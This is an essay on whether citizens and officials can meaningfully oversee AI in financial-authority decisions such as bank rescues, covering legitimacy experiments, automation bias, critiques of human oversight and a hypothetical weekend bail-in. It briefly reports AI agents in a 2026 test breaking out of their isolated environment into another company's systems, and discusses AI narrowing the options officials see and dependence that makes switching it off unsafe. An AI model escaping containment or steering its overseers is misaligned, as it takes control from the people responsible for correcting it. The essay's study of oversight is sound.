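Experiments can separate objections to AI from objections to a particular policy. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) gave 572 people in Germany a short text about how the EU divides its annual budget, along with the same pie chart of the result. Only the ending of the text differed. Politicians decided in one version, AI decided alone in another, and in the third politicians passed proposals made by AI.

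Respondents rated the process and its result from 1 to 5. The first row below covers what political scientists would call input legitimacy, the second throughput legitimacy, and the last two output legitimacy.

| Average rating | Politicians | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
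| The decision would achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| I accept the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

People rated AI alone lower than politicians on every measure. Expressed as correlations, the gaps were modest, at 0.25 for citizens' say, 0.15 for both fairness and acceptance, and 0.11 for reaching the goals. A correlation of 0.15 means that whether politicians or AI decided explains about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers.

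When AI made proposals and politicians decided, respondents gave lower ratings than for politicians alone on only one measure, how much say citizens had. The other differences between those two arrangements were too small to distinguish from chance. The budget was identical in all three versions, but respondents were less willing to accept it when AI alone had produced it. An authority could therefore make equally good decisions with AI and still lose support.

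The sample limits how well these figures generalize. The respondents were unpaid volunteers from a research panel, and 59 percent had been to university. They answered in April 2019, before most people had talked to a chatbot. But AI alone came last even though the text said that the AI would use all available data to deliver the best results, which is about as favorable a description as a real system could get.

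*With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) used a larger sample, with quotas to match Germany's population by age, gender and education. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 people read about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a public authority had to approve them in both cases. Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on how much say citizens had. The differences on fairness, goals and acceptance were 0.06 points or less and not statistically significant.

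A citizens' council gives people an unusually large say, so some of the 0.23-point gap may be due to the council rather than to AI. The experiment had no version in which AI decided alone, so it supports the earlier finding about AI with human approval but does not test the finding about AI alone.

Half the respondents also read a statement in which the economics minister called energy a weapon in an economic conflict. Governments often justify bank rescues similarly, as emergencies that call for unusual measures. The statement made people see national security as more important to the decision, but it had no measurable effect on how they judged the use of AI. The test was weak, because Russia's war in Ukraine was already in the news and even people who had not read the statement saw some security threat. Still, the result gives officials no reason to expect an emergency to make the public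 more willing to accept AI.

People in the UK, like those in Germany, prefer AI to advise rather than decide by itself. In three UK studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024), participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also thought AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

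That last result suggests that people would accept AI more readily in setting capital requirements than in choosing rescues. The average voter has no strong feelings about whether a bank's CET1 requirement should be 9 or 9.5 percent, but most voters have an opinion on whether the state should rescue rich institutions from their own mistakes.

### Accepting a decision that costs you money

People can think a process is fair and trust its result, yet refuse to accept that result when they lose by it. Respondents in the budget experiment said whether they accepted the decision, but none of them lost money, so their answers are weak evidence of what a bondholder would accept after a bail-in.

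People may accept a policy in principle but object when it affects them. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 percent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Opinion on bail-ins would show a similar gap if investors approved of making bondholders pay for a bank's losses until they found that bank's bonds in their own pension fund.

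*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment in which either a person or an algorithm redistributed money among the participants. This is a better comparison for a bank rescue than a medical scan is, because participants had something at stake and such decisions have no objectively correct answer. More than 60 percent of participants preferred the algorithm to decide, yet participants judged the human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interests and their ideas of fairness. They tolerated results they disagreed with if some principle of fairness could explain them, but reacted strongly against results that fitted no such principle.

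This is the best evidence that people can want a machine to divide money, and it conflicts with the budget experiment. It also shows why a poll taken before a crisis could mislead an authority. People may choose a machine before they know whether they will gain or lose, then like its decision less than a person's once they find out. The sums were far smaller than those in a bank failure.

How people react to unexplained results matters when a system chooses between creditors. Angry investors can at least recognise the principle that shareholders lose first. They would have no such principle to fall back on if a learning system spared one class of bonds and wiped out another because of a pattern in its data. The write-off of Credit Suisse's CoCos angered investors because it broke that rule, even though humans had ordered it.

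### Anger after a rescue

Nobody has tested AI on a decision with politics like those of a bank rescue. Rescues are rare, so most people have no settled view of how an authority should handle them. Rescues also move enormous sums between groups. The UK government put £137 billion into banks during the financial crisis, or roughly £2,200 per person, not counting any money it later recovered.

Even polls on bank rescues decided by humans are hard to interpret. In September 2008, a Pew Research Center poll asked Americans about the government investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57 percent called it the right thing to do. A Los Angeles Times/Bloomberg poll that month asked about using taxpayers' dollars to rescue private firms, and 55 percent said this was not the government's responsibility. The results differed because the first question mentioned security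 and the second mentioned taxpayers, not because the public changed its mind within days.

Public opinion later became less favorable. By 2012, Pew found that more Americans thought the loans to banks had been bad for the economy than good, although the Treasury had by then recovered more than it put into the banks. People could see that the bankers had kept their jobs, but not the depression that the rescue may have prevented.

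The bank failures of March 2023 revived the anger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 84 percent of Americans said taxpayers should not have to pay for problems caused by irresponsible bank management. The word "irresponsible" makes that statement hard to reject. Banks rather than taxpayers were to cover the cost of protecting depositors. In Switzerland, the lower house of parliament voted in April 2023 against 109 billion francs of guarantees for the Credit Suisse takeover. The vote had no practical effect because the government had already committed the money.

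Jeffrey Chwieroth and Andrew Walter argue in *The Wealth Effect* (2019) that voters have contradictory wishes about bank rescues. In the nineteenth century, few voters had much wealth for a banking crisis to destroy. As home ownership, pensions and borrowing spread, the middle class had more to lose and came to expect governments to protect it. Governments responded with larger and more frequent rescues, but voters often punish them anyway, because the help comes late, seems to favour other people or fails to prevent losses. Such punishment therefore doesn't show that the public wants an AI system that never rescues anyone.

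A hypothetical saver would pay €300 in taxes for a bank rescue but lose €2,000 from her pension if the bank were wound down. She knows about the tax but not what her pension fund owns, so she tells a pollster that she opposes bailouts. If the bank is then wound down, she is angry about the €2,000. Her wishes to avoid the tax and protect her pension are both reasonable, but no decision can satisfy both. A system trained on her poll answer would choose the wind-down, which costs her more.

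Chwieroth and Walter rely on historical comparisons, and voting rights and expectations of the state also changed as middle-class wealth grew, so it is hard to say how much of the demand for rescues comes from wealth alone. But if Chwieroth and Walter are even partly right, a government could not satisfy voters by handing the decision to an AI system with a strict no-rescue rule, because the voters who approved of the rule would ask ministers to override it as soon as it threatened their savings.

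### When an automated decision is wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a decision that takes money from people. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used annual income figures from the tax office to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was claiming benefits. She then received a demand for repayment and had to prove it wrong.

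Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued hundreds of thousands of people for welfare debts. In 2020 the government said it would refund A$721 million, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. The debts were also unlawful and fell on people with little money, so it is unclear from this case how much of the public anger was about automation.

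Research is mixed on whether people react worse to human or algorithmic mistakes. Lünich and colleagues cite evidence that human errors damage legitimacy more, but also that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a poor choice. Robodebt suggests that the distinction may matter less than it seems, because the public did not blame the computer for the mistakes. The royal commission questioned former ministers and senior officials in public about what they had known and why they had continued the scheme.

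Robodebt's victims could compare the government's figure with their own payslips, and it still took years to stop the scheme. Shareholders who believe that an AI system closed a sound bank would have no record to show what the bank would have been worth if it had stayed open. The government could find itself defending a decision that no minister had made, in a dispute that could go on indefinitely.

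### What a responsible official adds

The evidence is against letting AI decide alone, especially on rescues. Only one of these experiments compared all three arrangements, and its participants accepted AI alone the least, even though nobody lost anything. Participants in *Ruled by robots* and many young American voters were more willing to let a machine decide, so the resistance is neither universal nor fixed. But neither result shows that people would accept a large loss from a machine's decision.

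The evidence on public acceptance of AI is more favorable when a responsible official makes the decision. Two German experiments, on different subjects and three years apart, found no measurable loss of perceived fairness or acceptance when AI made proposals and people decided. Starke and Lünich think this is probably because politicians can change or overrule the AI's proposals. If so, acceptance depends on people believing the official has a real choice.

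An authority could test acceptance more directly before a crisis by surveying a representative sample about an invented bank failure. The description would vary whether a minister, an AI system or both together made the decision, whether the bank was rescued or wound down, and whether the respondent's own savings suffered. If 200 people read each of the twelve versions, 800 would judge each kind of decision-maker, enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the budget experiment. The survey would not reproduce the anger of people who had really lost their savings, but unlike the budget experiment, it would measure opinions about a bank failure.

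## Which decisions stay with people, and whether their oversight works

Whether an official has a real choice depends on the decision as well as on the official. Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for judging how far a financial authority can rely on AI for a task:

- **Data:** whether there are enough past cases for a system to learn from.
- **Changeability:** whether the rules stay fixed or the authority rewrites them as events unfold.
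- **Objectives:** whether people can state the aim clearly and check the system's actions against it.
- **Authority:** whether one official could decide, or whether it takes a committee or several institutions.
- **Responsibility:** whether it is clear which people must answer for any damage.
- **Consequences:** whether a mistake would be small, large but manageable, or catastrophic.

The table applies these criteria to four decisions. Danielsson and Uthemann rated the two bank failures, although they discuss resolving a large bank, not rescuing it. The ratings for the two capital decisions are not theirs but extend their method, starting from their ratings for routine microprudential work.

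| | Extra capital for one bank | Buffer for all banks | Closing a small bank | Rescuing a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of rating | Extension | Extension | Danielsson and Uthemann | Danielsson and Uthemann |
| Data | Ample on loans, thin on management | Limited | Limited | Rare |
| Changeability | Low | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Objectives | Mostly clear | Disputed | Clear | Complex |
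| Authority | Single | Committee | Mostly single | Multiple |
| Responsibility | Clear | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Often unclear |
| Consequences | Moderate | Moderate to severe | Moderate | Severe |

The countercyclical capital buffer applies to all banks and rises and falls with the credit cycle. In a banking system with €2 trillion of risk-weighted assets, raising the buffer by one percentage point raises banks' equity requirement by €20 billion. Banks usually get up to a year to comply, so a committee has to act while lending is booming and few people see a problem. AI can measure how fast credit is growing, but how much lending to give up now for a safer system in ten years is a political question.

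These ratings make closing a small bank look almost as suitable for AI as setting one bank's extra capital. That seems too generous, because the main difference between the two is whether anyone can undo the decision, and none of the six criteria covers that. The data rating may be too harsh for the United States, which has thousands of past bank failures to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann also give no weights, so an authority has to decide whether one bad rating outweighs five good ones.

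### The jobs that remain

People have to set the objective, since nobody can fully specify the aims of a rescue beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who sets objectives and reviews overall results without approving each case as over the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call a similar role "human in command" and give public policy as an example. For capital requirements, a board could decide how cautious the system should be and check each year whether banks' losses stayed within the level it had accepted.

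It is harder to choose in advance who bears the losses. Suppose a failing bank sold some of its bonds to pensioners and the rest to hedge funds. If the authority spares the pensioners, the hedge funds or taxpayers lose more. AI can calculate how much more, but there is no correct answer to test its choice against.

Ministers may also have to ask parliament to change the law. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a study by the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts accept suspending the law when it prevents the most effective response to a crisis. The dispute over Credit Suisse's bonds, which is still in the courts, suggests this acceptance has limits. A government that stretches the law needs people who will defend its decision for years.

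Foreign governments have to agree too. In September 2008, Barclays' plan to buy Lehman Brothers collapsed partly because British regulators would not waive a shareholder vote. An AI system could have predicted that objection, but only officials could have promised the regulators something in return for a waiver.

According to Danielsson and Uthemann, the authorities, affected firms, judges and ministers work out the response to a severe crisis together, and some of them reveal facts they had kept confidential. They also find solutions that nobody had listed. One of the paper's examples is Sweden in 1992, where officials split failed banks into a good part and a bad part. A language model in 2026 could also suggest unusual solutions, perhaps more than people would, but the people involved would still have to agree on one.

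The last two jobs are approving or stopping an action, and answering for it in public. They depend on each other, because a person can hardly answer for a decision she didn't understand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two tests. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons, and "tracing" requires a link from that behaviour to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The book's example of failure is a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national identity system. The system refused people food despite the constitution's commitment to food access, and no identifiable person bore real responsibility.

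### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

An official's approval protects a bank's owners and creditors only if the official can tell when the system is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Most experiments on it come from outside bank supervision, so they apply to supervision only by analogy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. An authority that lets officials approve a recommendation with one click but demands a ten-page memo to reject it would encourage the same behaviour.

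Training may help people reject wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, an estimated 8.3 percent of cadets followed it, compared with 18.2 percent of the public. Participants' beliefs about AI and their background in it made no measurable difference, so a general course on AI may not help supervisors much.

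A committee could do better than either figure, but only if its members judge independently. If five members each have an independent 18.2 percent chance of following a wrong recommendation, the chance that a majority follows it is about 4.5 percent. If they all rely on the same AI summary and make the same mistake, the chance is still 18.2 percent.

Expertise seems to matter as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Bank supervisors are also experts doing their own work, so they may be more alert than the online workers. But the survey also links the bias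 to forecasting tasks, and predicting whether a bank will fail is one.

The closest evidence on public officials is from the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

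People also reject good advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants assessed defendants before trial with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Teams gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than today's.

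An authority therefore needs to know whether the system or officials do a given task better before it decides how freely officials may overrule the system. It can find this out when the task is ranking banks for inspection, because results arrive within a year or two. Systemic rescues are too rare for such a comparison.

### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them, and the policies then legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by making them seem safe. As a result, governments adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, and front-line staff are blamed when something goes wrong.

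Kandikatla and Radeljić use the established term "moral crumple zone" for this misplaced blame. The person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. At a financial authority, a supervisor might resign after signing off on a mistaken closure, while the model that undervalued the bank stays in use.

The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness alone doesn't give them the time or information to find an error. The Act doesn't cover rescue decisions, but an authority could easily copy that wording into its own rules.

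One reply to Green is that his evidence predates 2022, and newer work suggests that experts oversee better than the online workers in many early experiments. Another is that poor oversight may result from poor working conditions, which an authority can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines three influences on the quality of oversight: the system's technical design, the individual overseer and that person's working environment. This fits Green's own more recent example of overseers with many cases to review on a tight schedule, reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Such workloads are mainly a problem for decisions about capital figures, not bank failures.

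*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier research: the power to change the outcome, an adequate understanding of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. These conditions are more demanding than the Comptroller's test of meaningful review, which mostly concerns expertise, authority and time. An official fails on self-control after thirty hours awake, and on intention if they mainly want protection from blame.

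None of these replies refutes Green's main point, that governments should not assume human oversight works. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically before the agency could adopt the system. This process is feasible for capital requirements, where an authority could publish the results of a trial. For rescues, most of the evidence would have to come from exercises and some would be confidential, so a parliamentary committee might need to examine it in private.

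### How advice becomes the decision

Oversight that works at first may stop working later. Danielsson (2025) says in *AI and financial stability* that promises to always keep a human in the loop are usually not credible as long as AI saves a lot of money. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how AI earns trust on simple, repetitive tasks and is then given harder ones. They compare this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do.

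Relying on AI is most dangerous in a crisis, when AI is least reliable and the decisions matter most. Danielsson and Uthemann call this wrong-way risk. An official who has seen 500 accurate loss estimates in calm years will be inclined to believe the 501st, even if it concerns a kind of security that has never failed before.

Financial authorities may come to rely on AI more slowly than banks do. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a bank that avoids AI earns lower profits, while supervisors face no equivalent pressure and work within public-sector restrictions. But budget cuts could also push authorities toward AI. Suppose an authority has 30 people who can value a loan book by hand, and it loses three a year without replacing them because the system does the work. After eight years, six are left. If a weekend valuation needs 20 people, the authority can no longer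 check the system, even though nobody decided to give up that ability.

Those who stay may lose the skill too. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The risk may be greater for officials who handle bank failures, because they may go years without practice, while the doctors practised every day.

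The system can also shape a decision by choosing which options officials see. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an AI may present a choice between something sensible and something disastrous, as human advisers sometimes do. The official then freely approves the sensible option, for good reasons, without knowing there were others. VoxEU's *How financial authorities can take advantage of artificial intelligence* describes how authorities could eventually become so dependent on AI that turning it off is impossible or very unsafe.

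### What might keep oversight real

**Writing reasons first.** Green discusses having people form a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's advice. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question an official is wrong 20 percent of the time and the AI 10 percent, independently. If she reads the recommendation first and always follows it, 10 percent of her decisions are wrong, and nothing shows her which ones. If she writes down her own answer first, she can recheck the 26 percent of cases where she and the AI disagree. When they agree, both are wrong less than 3 percent of the time.

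This takes little work for the few banks that fail each year. Officials could do it for only a random sample of the thousands of capital figures. People may also defend whatever they wrote first, so a colleague should review the disagreements.

Buying a second engine from a different vendor helps if its errors differ from the first's. Suppose 20 percent of the banks under examination are secretly insolvent, and each engine misses one in ten of those but never raises a false alarm. If the errors are independent and both engines clear a bank, the chance that it is insolvent is about 0.25 percent. If the engines usually miss the same banks, and both miss 8 percent of the insolvent ones, the chance is about 2 percent, roughly eight times what officials would believe if they assumed the errors were independent.

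Engines from different vendors can make the same errors, and Danielsson warns that people then take the engines' agreement as evidence that the answer is right. A second engine is still worth having, especially if it uses information the first lacks, but it can't replace an inspector who has visited the bank.

A loss estimate of €9 billion is more useful with a range of €4 billion to €16 billion, because officials can see whether their decision would change within that range. An authority can check ranges for ordinary conditions against later losses, but it can't do this for a new kind of crisis, where the range is likely to be too narrow. Danielsson and Uthemann add that authorities have often been reluctant to report how accurate their own figures are, so reporting ranges would require them to change their practices as well as their software.

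**Crisis exercises.** Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing AI on hypothetical crises. An authority could test its officials at the same time by planting a serious error in the system's advice. If 20 officials each face one planted error and four find it, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. Even at 44 percent, officials would miss more than half of such errors, so their approval would offer little protection. Officials who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than usual, so they may catch fewer errors in practice.

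**Limits on automatic action.** The safest system for advising on rescues can read data and write reports but has no means of moving money, changing a bank's capital requirement or publishing a decision. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber-security test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Danielsson stresses that the agents' autonomy came from the tools, data and permissions attached to the models, so an authority should restrict these with technical controls instead of relying on instructions.

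People can also let AI act with some independence within set limits. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, considers this "bounded autonomy" the most plausible arrangement in the near term, with AI working as a supervised co-pilot, a monitor or a tightly constrained executor of trades. An automatic liquidity facility with a fixed cap would fit, and people would oversee it mainly by choosing the cap.

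An authority should handle at least one simulated bank failure a year with the AI switched off. This keeps staff in practice and shows how many of them the authority needs to work without it. Another reason, from Danielsson, is that a hostile state can wait for a financial crisis before launching a cyberattack. The AI would then be most likely to fail on the weekend when officials needed it. Keeping enough staff to manage without the AI uses up some of the money it was supposed to save, so this is the remedy a finance ministry is most likely to cut.

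### From Friday noon to Monday morning

A hypothetical euro-area bank has assets of €200 billion. It owes €150 billion to depositors, €30 billion to bondholders and €8 billion to others, which leaves €12 billion of equity. Its risk-weighted assets are €100 billion, so its CET1 ratio is 12 percent, above the 10 percent it needs. It has €25 billion in cash and securities it can sell immediately.

At noon on Friday, a video spreads in which the bank's chief executive seems to admit that the bank can't pay its debts. Customers start withdrawing €3 billion an hour. Within minutes, the supervisor's AI flags the outflow, which it can do without human approval, and estimates that the video is probably fake. Danielsson warns that such a run starts before anyone can establish the truth. This one also draws attention to a real weakness, the bank's loans on office buildings.

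**Friday, 5 pm.** The bank has €10 billion in cash left when the main system for large euro payments closes to customers for the weekend. Instant payments continue around the clock, so another €100 million leaves every hour. The AI projects that the bank will have €3.7 billion on Monday at 8 am and face withdrawals of €20 billion that day. The central bank could lend €12 billion against the bank's remaining good collateral. The governor doesn't have to lend tonight, but she knows that an ordinary loan won't be enough on Monday if the projection is right.

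At 8 pm on Friday, two engines from different vendors estimate the losses on the office loans at €8 billion and €9 billion. Three supervisors write down their own estimates before opening the engines' reports. One of them, who inspected the bank in the spring, writes €13 billion because many of the building valuations were two years old. Both engines had used those valuations. Staff spend the night repricing the largest loans by hand and also arrive at about €13 billion.

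The table shows how the loss affects the bank and the bail-in it needs, in billions of euros.

| Loss on office loans | 4 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity left | 8 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Bail-in needed for a CET1 ratio of 10% | 1.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 12.4 |

**At 10 am on Saturday,** the ECB has to decide whether the bank is failing or likely to fail. One page of cash figures shows that the bank will be about €4 billion short on Monday even with the central bank's loan. Members can check the sum themselves and ask whether a private lender could fill the gap, so their approval is a real check on the decision. It would have been almost no check if they had seen only "probability of failure: 97 percent".

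At 6 pm on Saturday, the AI presents the Single Resolution Board with two options, a sale to the country's largest bank or a disorderly collapse. A board member asks which options it dropped. One was a bail-in that would keep the bank independent, with a €10 billion loan from the industry's resolution fund. The system had ranked it slightly lower on cost, but the sale would give one bank 40 percent of the country's deposits. The Board asks for a full scheme for each. If it had voted on only the sale and the collapse, it would formally have made the decision but would have had little real choice.

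**Sunday, 9 am.** Households own €5 billion of the bonds. The AI calculates that a bail-in of €9.7 billion would take 32 percent from every bondholder, or 39 percent from the others if households are spared. The Board may spare them only in exceptional circumstances. The finance minister could compensate them with about €1.6 billion of public money, but she would have to ask parliament, and she decides not to. The bank's London subsidiary holds €6 billion that British officials want to keep there. The chair of the Board spends an hour on the phone and promises that the subsidiary's customers will be able to withdraw their money on Monday.

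At 3 pm on Sunday, the Board adopts the bail-in. It sets the amount with a formula that converts as many bonds as needed to reach 10 percent, for any loss up to €16 billion. If the loss is larger, the Board has to meet again. The Commission's representative has followed the discussion since Saturday, so the Commission can endorse the scheme that evening with a good understanding of it. An official who first received 300 pages at ten at night and approved them twenty minutes later would not have read them.

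**At 1 am on Monday**, Asian markets open and property shares fall. The AI raises its loss estimate to €14 billion, which adds €900 million to the bail-in. An exhausted official with ten minutes to approve the change could not review it properly. The formula makes her approval unnecessary, because the Board considered this case on Sunday afternoon, when its members still had time to argue about it.

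**At 7 am on Monday**, the chair and the finance minister explain to the press why bondholders, including households, have lost money. A reporter asks why the loss is so much higher than the €9 billion that leaked on Friday. The chair can point to the old valuations, the inspector's note and the overnight fall in property shares.

The bank opens at 8 am on Monday with enough cash and credit to pay out €25.7 billion. An official watches the withdrawals and has the power to suspend payments. On Sunday the Board told her how much money could leave before she should suspend payments.
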